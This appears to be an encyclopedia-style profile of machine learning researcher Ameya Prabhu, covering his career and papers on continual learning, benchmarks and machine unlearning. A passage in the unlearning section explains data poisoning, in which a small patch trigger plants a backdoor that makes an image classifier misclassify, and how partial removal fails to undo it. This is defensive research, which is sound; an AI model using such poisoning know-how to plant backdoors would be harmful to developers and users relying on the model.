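# Ameya Prabhu: career and research from Hyderabad to Oxford and Tübingen

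## Career, early research and collaborators

Ameya Prabhu is a machine learning researcher who studied at the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad, earned a doctorate at the University of Oxford and then became a postdoctoral researcher in Tübingen, Germany. Prabhu's early papers are about Hindi text and about making neural networks smaller. Most of the later ones are about how models can keep learning, how to remove something they have learned, or how to test what they can do.

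Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Continual learning is training on data that keeps arriving, instead of once on a fixed dataset. Its persistent problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

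According to a copy of Prabhu's homepage stored in April 2026, Prabhu was then a postdoc at the Bethge Lab, Matthias Bethge's group at the Tübingen AI Center, and was looking for a new job. Two papers from that spring, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) and *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, May 2026), both list Prabhu's affiliation as the University of Tübingen and the Tübingen AI Center. Authors usually list the institution where they did the work, so the May paper does not show whether the job search had ended by then.

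### Hyderabad

IIIT Hyderabad's Center for Visual Information Technology (CVIT) lists Prabhu among its MS students on a profile page, CVIT's *Ameya Prabhu*. The page lists interests from computer vision and language processing to learning theory, but gives no dates. The computer science bibliography DBLP, on its page *Ameya Prabhu*, lists a first publication in 2015, on finding images from hand-drawn sketches, and a series of papers with Hyderabad colleagues up to 2018. The period from 2015 to 2018 is a fair guess at the student years, but the dates of entry and graduation cannot be established.

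Prabhu's advisers are nearly as hard to identify. Manish Shrivastava co-authored both language papers from 2016, and Anoop Namboodiri co-authored six conference papers on vision and on efficient networks between 2015 and 2022. They are the obvious candidates, but co-authorship alone does not show that either supervised Prabhu.

The better known of the two language papers is about sentiment, meaning whether a comment expresses a positive or negative opinion. Comments on Indian social media often mix Hindi and English, which linguists call code-mixing, and spell the Hindi in Roman letters. Such spelling is not standardized, which makes the text hard for software to process. The word for "very" may be written "bahut", "bohot" or "bhot", and a program that treats each whole word as a unit handles these as three unrelated words, two of which may be new to it. A program that processes single letters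 avoids that problem but has to learn which sequences of letters carry meaning.

In *Towards Sub-Word Level Compositions for Sentiment Analysis of Hindi-English Code Mixed Text*, Joshi, Prabhu and colleagues (2016) worked at the level between letters and whole words. Their model slides small filters along the letters, and each filter learns to respond to a short run of them, often close to a morpheme (a stem or ending that carries meaning). The resulting sequence then goes to an LSTM, a network that processes its input step by step and keeps a running memory of it. A misspelled word still shares most of its pieces with the correct spelling, so the model can still use them as evidence of sentiment.

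No suitable collection of labelled comments existed, so the team made one. On it, the sub-word model was 4 to 5% more accurate than traditional approaches and beat the only system then available for mixed Hindi-English sentiment by 18%. The smaller figure is more informative because the traditional methods could learn from the same new data, while a single existing system is a weak baseline. Both comparisons rest on the team's own dataset, which was hard to avoid. The preprint lists Prabhu as first author, while the conference version lists Aditya Joshi. The second paper of that year, with Vinayak Athavale as first author, also addressed a shortage of labelled data, in this case for identifying names in Hindi text.

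By 2018 Prabhu's research had turned to the size of neural networks. Each layer of a network turns one set of numbers into another, and in an ordinary dense layer every input is connected to every output. Many of those connections turn out to be unnecessary. The common remedy, pruning, deletes the least important connections after training, so training still requires the computation of the full network. In *Deep Expander Networks* (2018), Prabhu, Girish Varma and Namboodiri instead fixed a sparse set of connections before training began.

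A dense layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs connects every input to every output, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections. If each output connects to only 8 inputs, the layer needs 8 × 64 = 512 connections, or 87.5% fewer. In general, a layer with *n* inputs and *D* connections per output has a fraction *D*/*n* of the dense total. In an image network, each connection is a small filter, typically of nine weights, so the same layer drops from 36,864 weights to 4,608.

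The hard part is deleting seven in eight connections without cutting parts of the network off from each other, and expander graphs make this possible. An expander is a graph (a set of points joined by lines) with few lines but no bottlenecks. Under one standard definition, every set *S* of up to half the points on one side has more neighbours than members, with |N(*S*)| ≥ (1 + γ)|*S*| for some fixed γ above zero. Random wiring produces such graphs with high probability. When layers wired this way are stacked, any input can influence all outputs within a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the layer's width.

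Grouped convolutions are a popular way to thin out a layer. They could split the 64 channels into eight blocks of eight and connect each block only to itself, which also takes 512 connections. But unless the network shuffles the channels between layers, an output in the first block never receives anything from the other seven, however deep the network is. Under random wiring, an output two layers up misses any given input with probability (1 − 8/64)⁸, about 0.34, so on average it draws on about 42 of the 64 inputs.

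| Wiring of a 64-to-64 layer | Connections per layer | Inputs that reach one output after 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4,096 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Eight separate groups | 512 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Random, 8 per output | 512 | 8 | about 42 | nearly all 64 |

In experiments on MobileNet, a network designed for phones, expander wiring gave 4% better accuracy than grouped convolutions at the same sparsity. This is the right comparison for the claim because the two versions have the same number of connections and differ only in how they are arranged. Speed is a separate matter. A network with an eighth of the connections will not normally run eight times as fast, because graphics chips handle regular blocks of numbers much better than scattered ones.

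In two other papers from 2018, Prabhu worked with Namboodiri and the students Vishal Batchu, Rohit Gajawada and Sri Aurobindo Munagala on a different way to shrink networks. They used binarization, which stores a weight as one of two values instead of as a full-precision number. In one paper they applied it to sketch recognition, and in the other they looked for a mix of binary and full-precision parts that would save memory without losing too much accuracy.

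### Between Hyderabad and Oxford

It is unclear where Prabhu worked in 2019. DBLP lists two of Prabhu's papers from that year but does not record employers. One was written with Charles Dognin and Maneesh Singh, and the other, with four co-authors, is about recommending a suitable model for an unfamiliar image dataset.

The paper with Dognin and Singh, which matters for his later work, is about active learning, in which the model picks the examples it would learn most from so that people don't have to be paid to label the whole dataset. A common rule is to pick the examples whose predicted labels are least certain, often measured by entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the probabilities that the model gives to each possible label. A 50–50 split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 split about 0.47, so the first example would be labelled before the second. Earlier researchers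 had worried that this rule produces a lopsided sample, full of unusual examples from one part of the data, and had devised corrections that required heavy computation.

Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019), in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, tested whether the concern about sampling bias was justified for text classification with neural networks. Using a small, fast classifier called FastText.zip, they found that plain entropy selection was robust to sampling bias and to changes in the number of examples selected at a time. It also chose much the same examples as methods that need more computation, such as using an ensemble of several networks. They also proposed a simple baseline, a method for comparison with more elaborate ones, that outperformed the best published results. A year later, Prabhu took the same approach in continual learning with GDumb, comparing a simple method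 with many complicated ones.

### Oxford

*Scalable Continual Deep Learning With Computational Cost Considerations* is Prabhu's doctoral thesis, submitted to Oxford's Department of Engineering Science from Linacre College and dated February 2025. In it, Prabhu brings together six papers and argues for judging continual learning methods by what they achieve with limited computation. The Torr Vision Group, Oxford professor Philip Torr's research group, lists Prabhu among its graduated doctoral students.

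The thesis gives no start date, but Prabhu was working under Torr by October 2020 at the latest. In the acknowledgements, Prabhu thanks Torr for protection from the funders' pressure between October 2020 and October 2022, when Prabhu "admittedly had little research output". DBLP lists only one new paper for 2021 and two for 2022, then six for 2023 and nine for 2024 by early October. GDumb appeared at a conference in 2020, just before this period, with Torr and Puneet Dokania as the only co-authors.

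Prabhu thanks Dokania, Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun for supervising individual projects. Torr and Adel Bibi advised the doctorate as a whole. Bibi co-authored six of the papers from 2023 and 2024, four about continual learning and two about evaluating models or tracing their abilities back to their training data. Hasan Hammoud co-authored the same four continual learning papers, and in the thesis Prabhu calls Hammoud "my greatest influence".

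Prabhu continued to work with researchers in Hyderabad. Shashwat Goel studied there from 2019 to 2024 and wrote a thesis on machine unlearning under Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a professor at the institute, according to Goel's *Curriculum Vitae*. Goel and Prabhu share first authorship of two unlearning papers, the first a 2022 preprint, and Kumaraguru is a co-author of both. They did much of this work remotely, and Prabhu estimates that he spent several hundred to thousands of hours on video calls with Goel and Hammoud. In 2024, Kumaraguru also worked with Prabhu on RanDumb, a continual learning paper in the style of GDumb, and on a method for proving olympiad geometry problems.

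### Tübingen

The geometry paper had another co-author from outside Hyderabad, Matthias Bethge. He holds a chair in machine learning and computational neuroscience at the University of Tübingen and directs the Tübingen AI Center, which the university runs jointly with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, according to Bethge Lab's *Bethgelab ❤️ ELLIS*. Prabhu and Bethge's first joint preprint dates from February 2024, a full year before the date on Prabhu's thesis, and four more followed by autumn 2024, so they were collaborating before Prabhu took the job in Tübingen.

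It is also unclear when the job began. In the acknowledgements, Prabhu describes a move to Germany as upcoming, and the PostTrainBench paper listed the Tübingen affiliation by March 2026. The job most likely started between the two.

Vishaal Udandarao was already there. According to *Vishaal Udandarao*, a profile from the European research network ELLIS, his doctorate at Cambridge and Tübingen ran from October 2022 to September 2025 and was on continual learning for models that handle more than one kind of data, such as images and text. He and Prabhu wrote five papers together in 2024. Prabhu is first author and Udandarao second on one about testing models efficiently as benchmarks grow. Udandarao is first author and Prabhu second on another, about how often a concept has to occur in the training data before a model can recognise it. A sixth paper, on building benchmarks out of single test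 questions, came out in 2025.

Goel moved to Tübingen in 2024 for a doctorate at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute, with Jonas Geiping and Douwe Kiela as advisers. Goel and Prabhu have since moved on from unlearning. FutureSim, on which Goel is a joint first author and Prabhu the fourth of eight authors, is about AI agents that forecast news events. An agent here is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task.

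### Research aims and values

The April 2026 copy of Prabhu's homepage describes a five-part research programme, some of it more hope than plan. The first part returns to continual learning, this time for agents. Prabhu wants systems that detect when their reasoning has stalled, correct it, and remember past mistakes without catastrophic forgetting. This differs greatly from the Oxford papers, which studied whether image classifiers could learn new categories.

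In the boldest research direction on the homepage, Prabhu hypothesizes that post-training, the further training that makes a general pretrained model more useful, could be a general method for discovering new knowledge. Pretraining, in Prabhu's view, "crystallizes existing knowledge". The proposal relies on dense rewards, which credit useful intermediate steps as well as a correct final answer, and on rewarding a model for exploring where it can forecast the consequences. A related aim is for software to break a long task into parts, assign them to subordinate agents and choose the most promising next step. The homepage lists these as directions, without results. PostTrainBench addresses the narrower question of whether agents can carry out post-training by themselves.

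Prabhu writes on his homepage that he wants benchmarks to diagnose, question by question, where one model fails and a competitor succeeds, instead of ranking models. Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly rank equally, yet they may differ on as many as 60 of those questions, and a developer who sees only the totals can't tell what to fix. The last of his five aims is forecasting, in particular whether a language model can turn a vague research hunch into a testable prediction.

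Prabhu's stated values include results that "just work in other contexts" and simple, principled algorithms tested in real settings, "not under the streetlight of convenience". (The phrase alludes to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.) His papers fit this description from the 2019 entropy baseline onwards. But a preference for simple methods can steer a researcher towards the cases where they happen to win. How convincing the later results are therefore depends on whether the elaborate methods were properly tuned and tested in the conditions they were designed for.

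Prabhu also hopes to use mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested people to a good outcome, to keep gatekeepers from controlling technology by default. On open research, Prabhu's homepage points to a statement from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which is free to read, and to The Cost of Knowledge, a pledge by academics to withhold their work from the publisher Elsevier. In line with this, Prabhu's GitHub account, drimpossible, has public code for the Hindi-English sentiment model, the expander networks, the active learning study and GDumb, and for later work on compute budgets and corrective unlearning.

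## Continual learning tested against simple methods and equal budgets

Prabhu's Oxford papers argue that much of the reported progress in continual learning disappears when methods are compared with a simple baseline or held to an equal compute budget. The thesis starts with GDumb and RanDumb, two intentionally simple methods that do surprisingly well on the field's standard tests. Two further papers let a learner store all its data but limit its compute. These experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used image classifiers, so their conclusions may not hold for large pretrained models.

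A typical test takes MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and presents the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The learner can keep a few hundred old images. In easier versions, the tester reveals which pair a test image belongs to, so random guessing gets half the answers right instead of a tenth. Prabhu objects that researchers each pick their own combination of such rules, and that methods tuned to one combination fail on another.

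### GDumb

GDumb, short for Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner, contains no special machinery against forgetting. The sampler fills a memory of *k* images. It stores an arriving image if the class is new, or if that class has fewer than *k*/*c* images in memory, where *c* is the number of classes seen so far. When the memory is full, it first deletes a random image from the largest class. With six slots and a stream that moves from cats to dogs to birds, it works like this:

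| Arriving image | Quota per class | What the sampler does | Cats | Dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six cats | 6 | Stores them | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Seventh cat | 6 | Discards it | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| First dog | New class | Replaces a cat | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Second and third dogs | 3 | Replaces two cats | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth dog | 3 | Discards it | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| First bird | New class | Breaks the tie at random, here replacing a dog | 3 | 2 | 1 |
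| Second bird | 2 | Replaces a cat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Third bird | 2 | Discards it | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When someone wants a prediction, the learner trains a new network from scratch on the six stored images. There is no older network to forget anything, but the other eight of the fourteen images have no influence on the prediction.

Surprisingly, this approach mostly did not lose badly to methods that also learn from every passing image. The table gives some of the main comparisons. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are sets of tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

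| Test | Images stored | GDumb | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pairs of classes | 500 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR10, pairs of classes | 500 | 45.8% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR10, pairs of classes | 1,000 | 61.3% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR10, pairs that partly overlap in time | 500 | 45.8% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR100, groups of five, group revealed | 1,105 | 60.3% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR100, groups of five, many passes allowed | 2,000 | 45.2% | 63.8% |

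In the last row, GDumb lost by a wide margin to BiC, which corrects a network's bias towards recently learned classes. In another CIFAR100 test, which starts with a network trained on 50 classes and adds the rest one at a time, BiC fell to 47.1% and GDumb reached 58.4%. Prabhu suggests that corrections like BiC's deteriorate over many small steps. That may be right, but the starting network changed along with the step size, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

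Other researchers quickly adopted GDumb. *Smaller Is Better* (2021), a study of whether to store many compressed images or fewer high-quality ones, used GDumb as its learning method and described it as a proposed standard baseline.

The strongest objection to GDumb is that any benchmark where such a simple method wins is a bad one, and that the methods it beats may still be useful elsewhere. Prabhu agrees about the benchmarks, and BiC's win over GDumb suggests that elaborate methods do preserve something valuable when they can make repeated passes over the data. GDumb's results are stronger evidence against one-pass benchmarks than against these methods as a whole.

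Retraining from memory also has drawbacks. In an appendix, Prabhu varies the number of passes over 500 stored CIFAR10 images, using a more compact network. GDumb needed 64 passes to reach 39.9% accuracy, about the same as the best rival's 40.0%, and 512 passes to reach 47.5%. Sixty-four passes amount to 32,000 image views, fewer than the 48,750 images in the stream, so a single training run takes little computation. On one benchmark, GDumb took 60 seconds, while A-GEM, a well-known efficient rival, took 449 seconds on a faster chip. But a system that must answer after each of ten updates could need ten training runs, or 600 seconds. Prabhu's later paper on budgets calls GDumb "degenerate but well-performing". *FETCH* (2024), which builds on GDumb, adds that licences or privacy rules may forbid storing the raw images.

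### RanDumb

Unlike GDumb, which learns only from the images it stores, RanDumb learns a little from every image and stores none. Prabhu and Shiven Sinha share first authorship of the RanDumb paper, *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024).

A deep classifier turns pixels into useful features, called a representation, and then separates the classes using those features. RanDumb keeps a simple classifier but replaces the learned features with a fixed random formula. It draws *D* random vectors **ω** before seeing any data and turns the pixel values **x** of each image into

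φ(**x**) = (1/√*D*) [cos(**ω**₁ᵀ**x**), sin(**ω**₁ᵀ**x**), …, cos(**ω**ᴅᵀ**x**), sin(**ω**ᴅᵀ**x**)].

In the experiments this gave about 25,000 features per image. Multiplying two such lists together approximates exp(−γ‖**x** − **y**‖²), which is near 1 for two similar images and near 0 for very different ones. RanDumb then keeps a running average **μ** of the features for each class and one matrix **S** recording how the features vary together. It assigns a new image to the class with the smallest distance

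(φ(**x**) − **μ**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (φ(**x**) − **μ**).

Averages come out the same whatever order the images arrive in, so catastrophic forgetting can't occur. Prabhu compared RanDumb with methods that train a deep network on one class at a time:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanDumb | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| PEC, the best rival that stores no images | 92.3% | 58.9% | 26.5% | 14.9% |
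| VAE-GC, with learned features | 84.0% | 42.7% | 19.7% | 12.1% |
| Network trained on all classes together, one pass | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

RanDumb beat PEC by 2.1 to 6.0 points on three datasets and lost by 3.3 on CIFAR10. It beat VAE-GC by 5.6 to 14.3 points. That comparison tests the claim most directly because, by Prabhu's account, the two methods differ only in their features. Removing either part of RanDumb lowered its CIFAR10 accuracy, from 55.6% to 30.0% without **S** and to 41.6% with raw pixels in place of the random features.

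These results are weak evidence against learned features in general, because the networks saw each tiny image only once, whereas ordinary deep learning makes hundreds of passes. Even the network trained on all classes together reached only 33.0% on CIFAR100. Prabhu similarly concludes that the benchmarks may be too constrained for useful features to form. More storage also changes the ranking, and with 1,000 stored images, GDumb beat RanDumb on CIFAR10 by 5.6 points.

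The team also tested a version for pretrained networks, which uses the network's frozen features instead of the random ones. On a dataset of car models, it scored 69.1%, against 18.2% for SLCA, a method that keeps training the network. The general lesson that careless updating can ruin good features is sound. But the rival methods ran with their original settings on a stream that now delivered one class at a time, and three of them scored below 7% on all five datasets in one comparison. Such low scores may be due to poor tuning as much as to flaws in the methods.

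### Storage and computation

Standard continual learning tests limit how much data a learner can store but usually not how long it can compute. Prabhu argues that commercial systems are limited more by computation than by storage. For example, storing CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs with location labels, would have cost about $350 million at 1987 prices and $83 at 2017 prices, while training a plain model on it costs over $2,000.

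The difference is smaller in Prabhu's own large experiments. For the biggest dataset, the thesis lists $10 for a month's storage and $35 for the training run, so four months of storage would cost more than the training. A four-month stream would also need more training, but storage is not a negligible cost in these experiments.

Privacy is a better reason to limit storage. Prabhu answers that networks can leak their training images anyway, and that deletion laws don't let the learning algorithm choose which images to keep. Both points are correct, but they don't mean that a company may keep the images.

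*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) reversed the usual rule by limiting compute instead of access to past data. Every method could use all past data but had a fixed compute budget at each of 20 steps. One set of experiments added 1.2 million images from 1,000 new classes to 1.2 million already stored. Another used 580,000 photographs of landmarks in order of upload. On the larger dataset, a plain method could make 400 updates per step, using 1,500 images for each. This gave it 600,000 image views per step, equal to 40% of the number of stored images at the fifth step and 25% at the last.

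The team tested three families of methods against plain replay, which simply trains on a sample of old and new images:

- **Sampling** methods choose which stored images to train on. The costly ones first run the model on three times as many candidates as they need.
- **Distillation** runs the previous model alongside the new one and penalises the new one for departing from its outputs.
- **Last-layer correction** adjusts the final layer of the network, where recent classes tend to crowd out old ones.

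To give each method the same amount of computation, the team assumed that computing an output takes half as long as working out how to change the weights. An ordinary update then takes 1 + 2 = 3 units, and the budget allows 400 of them. Compute-heavy sampling adds three units for checking candidates, so it got 200 updates. Last-layer correction adds almost no computation and kept all 400. Distillation adds one unit for the previous model, making four, which should allow 300 updates. It got 267 because the team counted the extra unit as half an update instead of a third.

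In more than 1,500 GPU hours of experiments, none of the three families consistently beat plain replay. On the larger dataset, distillation scored close to plain replay in the main comparison, with 54.9% against 55.9% when the new images came in random order and 64.0% against 64.9% when the new classes arrived in turn. The accounting slip might explain part of those gaps, but it can hardly explain the result on landmark images, where distillation scored 26.4% and plain replay 35.7%.

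Prabhu writes in the thesis that the traditional methods failed "with no exception" to beat uniform sampling. This is slightly overstated, since class balancing, which GDumb uses, beat uniform sampling by 2.5 points in one setting. The team then added class balancing to the baseline.

A fair objection is that the study removed the problem the older methods were built to solve. Distillation helps a model remember data it can no longer access, and here the model could access all of it. The size of the budget also matters, since on the landmark data the final gap between distillation and plain replay shrank from 11.4 points with 40 updates per step to 3.9 with 400. The result is strong evidence about systems with plenty of storage and little computing time, but much weaker evidence about a device that must delete its data.

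*Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023), by Prabhu and five co-authors, proposes a different method for streams that move too fast for repeated training. A frozen pretrained network turns each image into 256 numbers, which the system stores with the correct label. To classify a new image, the system finds the most similar stored entries and takes a vote among their labels. An approximate search reduces tens of millions of comparisons to a few hundred. Prabhu reports that this method beat those that kept training the network at predicting the next images, by 35 points on landmarks and 5 on CLOC. He also reports a lead of about 20 points on both in retaining old knowledge.

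Another thesis paper, which Hammoud and Prabhu led together, casts doubt on the 35 points. Neighbouring images in these streams often share a label, as when a tourist uploads ten pictures of one cathedral. A classifier can therefore score well by repeating recent labels, without using the image at all. When tested on slightly later images, the voting method still led existing methods by 5 to 10 points, and it uses very little compute. Its main weakness is that it depends on good features that someone else has trained, and never improves them.

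### Large pretrained models

The most serious objection to this work is that results on small image sets may not carry over to large pretrained models. The survey *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025) supports this concern, reporting that models trained from scratch respond differently from pretrained ones, and that pretrained models also differ in which methods help. The budgeted study had already hinted at this. Training only the last layer left a model 23.7 points behind full training when it started from ordinary pretraining, but only 9.5 points behind with stronger pretraining.

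Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, to which Prabhu was a core contributor. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in 20 successive updates. They used 41 datasets as new material and another 22 to measure whether the model kept its general abilities. As in the Oxford work, they limited computation but not storage. They measured computation by multiplying each method's calculations by its peak memory use relative to full training. A method that needed 60% of the calculations and half the memory of full training would count as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it could take over three times as many training steps.

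Plain fine-tuning, which just continues training on the new data, learned the new material well but kept less of the old. Traditional continual learning methods did the reverse. Fine-tuning combined with model merging, which blends the weights of several versions of a model, gave the best balance. This partly supports the Oxford conclusion, since a fairly simple method, though not the simplest, did best under a compute budget. Roth and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning made poor use of extra computation.

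For language models, the best evidence is from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, a study that Prabhu and Bethge supervised jointly. It asks how much models forget during post-training. Average scores can hide this, because remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. The team therefore counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses:

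forgetting = max(*F* − (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*), 0),

where *F* is the share of answers that went from right to wrong, *a* and *b* are the accuracies before and after, and *k* is the number of options per question. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right both times, but 12% of its answers go from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. The average shows no change. The correction is 0.3/3 × 0.3 = 3%, which leaves 9% forgotten.

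Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training and mostly found low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Teaching models to follow instructions or to reason often improved their mathematics. The forgetting was far milder than the catastrophic forgetting in much of the earlier literature. This result fits Prabhu's older complaint that laboratory tests of continual learning don't resemble practice.

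The study doesn't show that special methods are unnecessary. The team compared finished public models, whose developers may already have taken care to limit forgetting, and did not give competing methods equal budgets. Some apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the required format, as when a model replied in computer code. The models also chose their words partly at random, so some answers could have changed without any loss of knowledge. Merging, which had worked for CLIP, did not reliably help, and blending a coding model with its original version made it worse. The team merged only two versions at a time, where earlier work often used eight or more, so the conflict between the two studies remains unresolved. The language models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

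## Machine unlearning as a way to correct trained models

The goal of machine unlearning is to make a model forget something it has learned, which researchers in continual learning try to prevent. Prabhu's work on unlearning first addressed how to tell whether a model has really forgotten something, then how to repair models that had learned from bad data, and later what unlearning can do for AI safety.

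### A test with swapped labels

The surest way to remove data from a model is to train a new model without that data. This is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed shortcuts, known as inexact unlearning, that adjust the existing model instead. In principle, a shortcut succeeds if nobody could distinguish the adjusted model from one trained without the deleted data.

Researchers usually checked whether unlearning had worked by deleting random images, or every image of one class, and comparing the result with a retrained model. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) argued that these checks miss too much. They proved that two networks can have nearly identical weights and similar test errors, yet differ greatly in fairness or resistance to inputs designed to fool them. It is also unclear what trace of the data to look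 for after random deletions. The preprint's first version, by Goel, Prabhu and Kumaraguru, was titled *Evaluating Inexact Unlearning Requires Revisiting Forgetting*.

Their Interclass Confusion test therefore plants a trace on purpose:

1. Choose two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swap the labels of some images from each.
2. Train a model on the whole dataset, wrong labels included.
3. Tell the unlearning method to delete exactly the mislabelled images.
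4. Count how often the model still mistakes cats for dogs and dogs for cats, both on the deleted images and on new ones.

Mistakes on the deleted images suggest that the model still has them memorised individually, while mistakes on new images mean that it has generalised the error it learned from them. A model retrained without the deleted images provides a baseline, since some cats look like dogs and might be misclassified anyway.

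The team also proposed two simple baselines, much as Prabhu had done with GDumb. One retrains only the last few layers of the network from scratch. The other continues training those layers on the remaining data and relies on catastrophic forgetting to remove what the network learned from the deleted data. The table shows an experiment in which each method had to delete one class from a small set of five.

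| Method | New images of the deleted class still recognised | Overall test error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 97.3% | 16.3% | – |
| Amnesiac | 21.6% | 74.3% | 1.7 s |
| LCODEC | 20.2% | 80.3% | 226.9 s |
| Continued training, last 10 layers | 9.3% | 29.4% | 5.2 s |
| Retraining, last 10 layers | 0.0% | 32.6% | 10.8 s |
| Retraining, whole network | 0.0% | 32.5% | 12.3 s |

The best possible error here is about 32.5%, because a model that has forgotten a class gets every image in that class wrong. Random guessing would give an error of 80%, and two published methods, Amnesiac and LCODEC, left the model doing little better than that. A third, Fisher, took 142 seconds, compared with 10 for retraining its network, and its model still recognised 98% of the deleted class. The baselines clearly did better, though retraining ten layers took only an eighth less time than retraining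 everything.

Deleting a whole class was an easy test of unlearning. A 110-layer network appeared to have completely forgotten the class after only its last layer was retrained. The confusion test showed that earlier layers still held information from the swapped labels, which is good evidence against methods that change only the last layer.

It also showed why erasing bad data may not be enough. If half the cats are labeled "dog" and half the dogs "cat", a model can't learn to tell them apart. Once the bad labels are gone, the model still has to learn the difference.

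A method that fails the test can't handle arbitrary deletions, but one that passes may still leave other traces. Goel and colleagues could not say what score should count as passing. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), by other researchers, used confusion measures inspired by the test.

### When most of the bad data is unknown

The confusion test gives the unlearning method a complete list of the bad images, but a company that has trained a model on millions of web pages will rarely have such a list. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked what the company can do when it has found only some of the corrupted data.

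Let *T* be the training set, *C* the corrupted part of it and *F* the part of *C* that the developer has found. The share found is

α = |*F*| / |*C*|.

The method receives the trained model, *T* and *F*, and returns a corrected model *M*. It has two aims, both measured on new data. *D* stands for the kind of input that the corruption affects, such as every image that contains an attacker's trigger:

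- corrected accuracy = P(*M*(*x*) = *y* | *x* ∈ *D*), the share of affected inputs that the model now gets right;
- retained accuracy = P(*M*(*x*) = *y* | *x* ∉ *D*), the share of all other inputs that it gets right.

The ideal is a model retrained without any of *C*. One way to rank methods is by the smallest α at which they reach, say, 90% of the ideal's corrected accuracy. The definition assumes that *F* is a random sample of *C*, which is reasonable if the developer has carefully checked a random part of the dataset.

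In unlearning for privacy, someone asks a company to delete personal data and specifies all of it. The data is usually accurate, deleting it tends to make the model slightly worse, and the method must withstand audits for leftover traces. Corrective unlearning should improve the model and needs no privacy guarantee. The biggest difference is that the list of data to remove may be incomplete (α below 1). Retraining without the listed data can then fail, whereas it works for privacy, where the challenge is to get the same result with less computation.

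Suppose an attacker adds a small white patch to 1,000 of 50,000 training images and labels them all "aeroplane". Altering training data to make a model misbehave is called data poisoning, and here the model learns to call anything with the patch an aeroplane. The developer checks a random tenth of the dataset and finds 100 of the poisoned images, so α = 100/1,000 = 0.1. Removing them leaves 49,900 images for retraining, of which 900 still have the patch, so the poisoned share falls only from 2.0% to 1.8%. Those 900 are all still labelled "aeroplane", so the new model learns the same rule.

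The experiments suggest that far fewer than 900 would do. Goel and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR10, using a patch that covers 0.3% of each image. Retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found about 80% of them, so roughly 100 leftover images were enough to keep the attack alive. For the second type of corruption they swapped labels between cats and dogs, this time in 10% of the data. They compared five methods, with α ranging from 0.1 to 1:

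| Method | What it does | Poisoning | Swapped labels | Change in retained accuracy (poisoning / swapped labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again without the known bad images | No gain below about 80% found | Improves steadily as α rises | +0.8 / +0.4 points |
| Continued training | Trains the old model further without them | Worse than Scrub | Better than Scrub | +1.0 / +0.8 |
| Scrub | Pushes the model away from its old answers on them and preserves the rest | Better than continued training, still poor | Worse than continued training | +0.7 / −3.3 |
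| BadT | Makes its answers on them random | Poor | Poor | +0.3 / +0.2 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | Shrinks weights that matter unusually much to them | Works with 10% found | No gain | −8.9 / −1.6 |

SSD's success with poisoning shows that a small sample can be enough, probably because the patch rule depends on a few weights. For poisoning, some weights mattered up to about 800 times as much to the known bad images as to the rest, while for swapped labels no ratio reached 200. Confusion between cats and dogs seems to be spread over many weights, leaving no small group for SSD to shrink. Even for poisoning, SSD lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images by nearly nine points, which many users would not accept.

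Scrub also did well with a small sample on medical tissue scans, which had only two possible labels. With two labels, a model that moves away from the wrong one can only choose the right one.

The study covered two simple kinds of corruption in image classifiers and assumed that every image on the developer's list was actually bad. But its main warning has held up. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) adopts the same setting and also rejects retraining as the ideal when some bad data remains.

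Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain more of the pattern in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* by adding a second dimension, regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Poisoned images share a patch, so the model can relearn the whole rule from a few that were missed. A randomly mislabelled image mostly damages the model's answer on that image, so finding each one helps a little.

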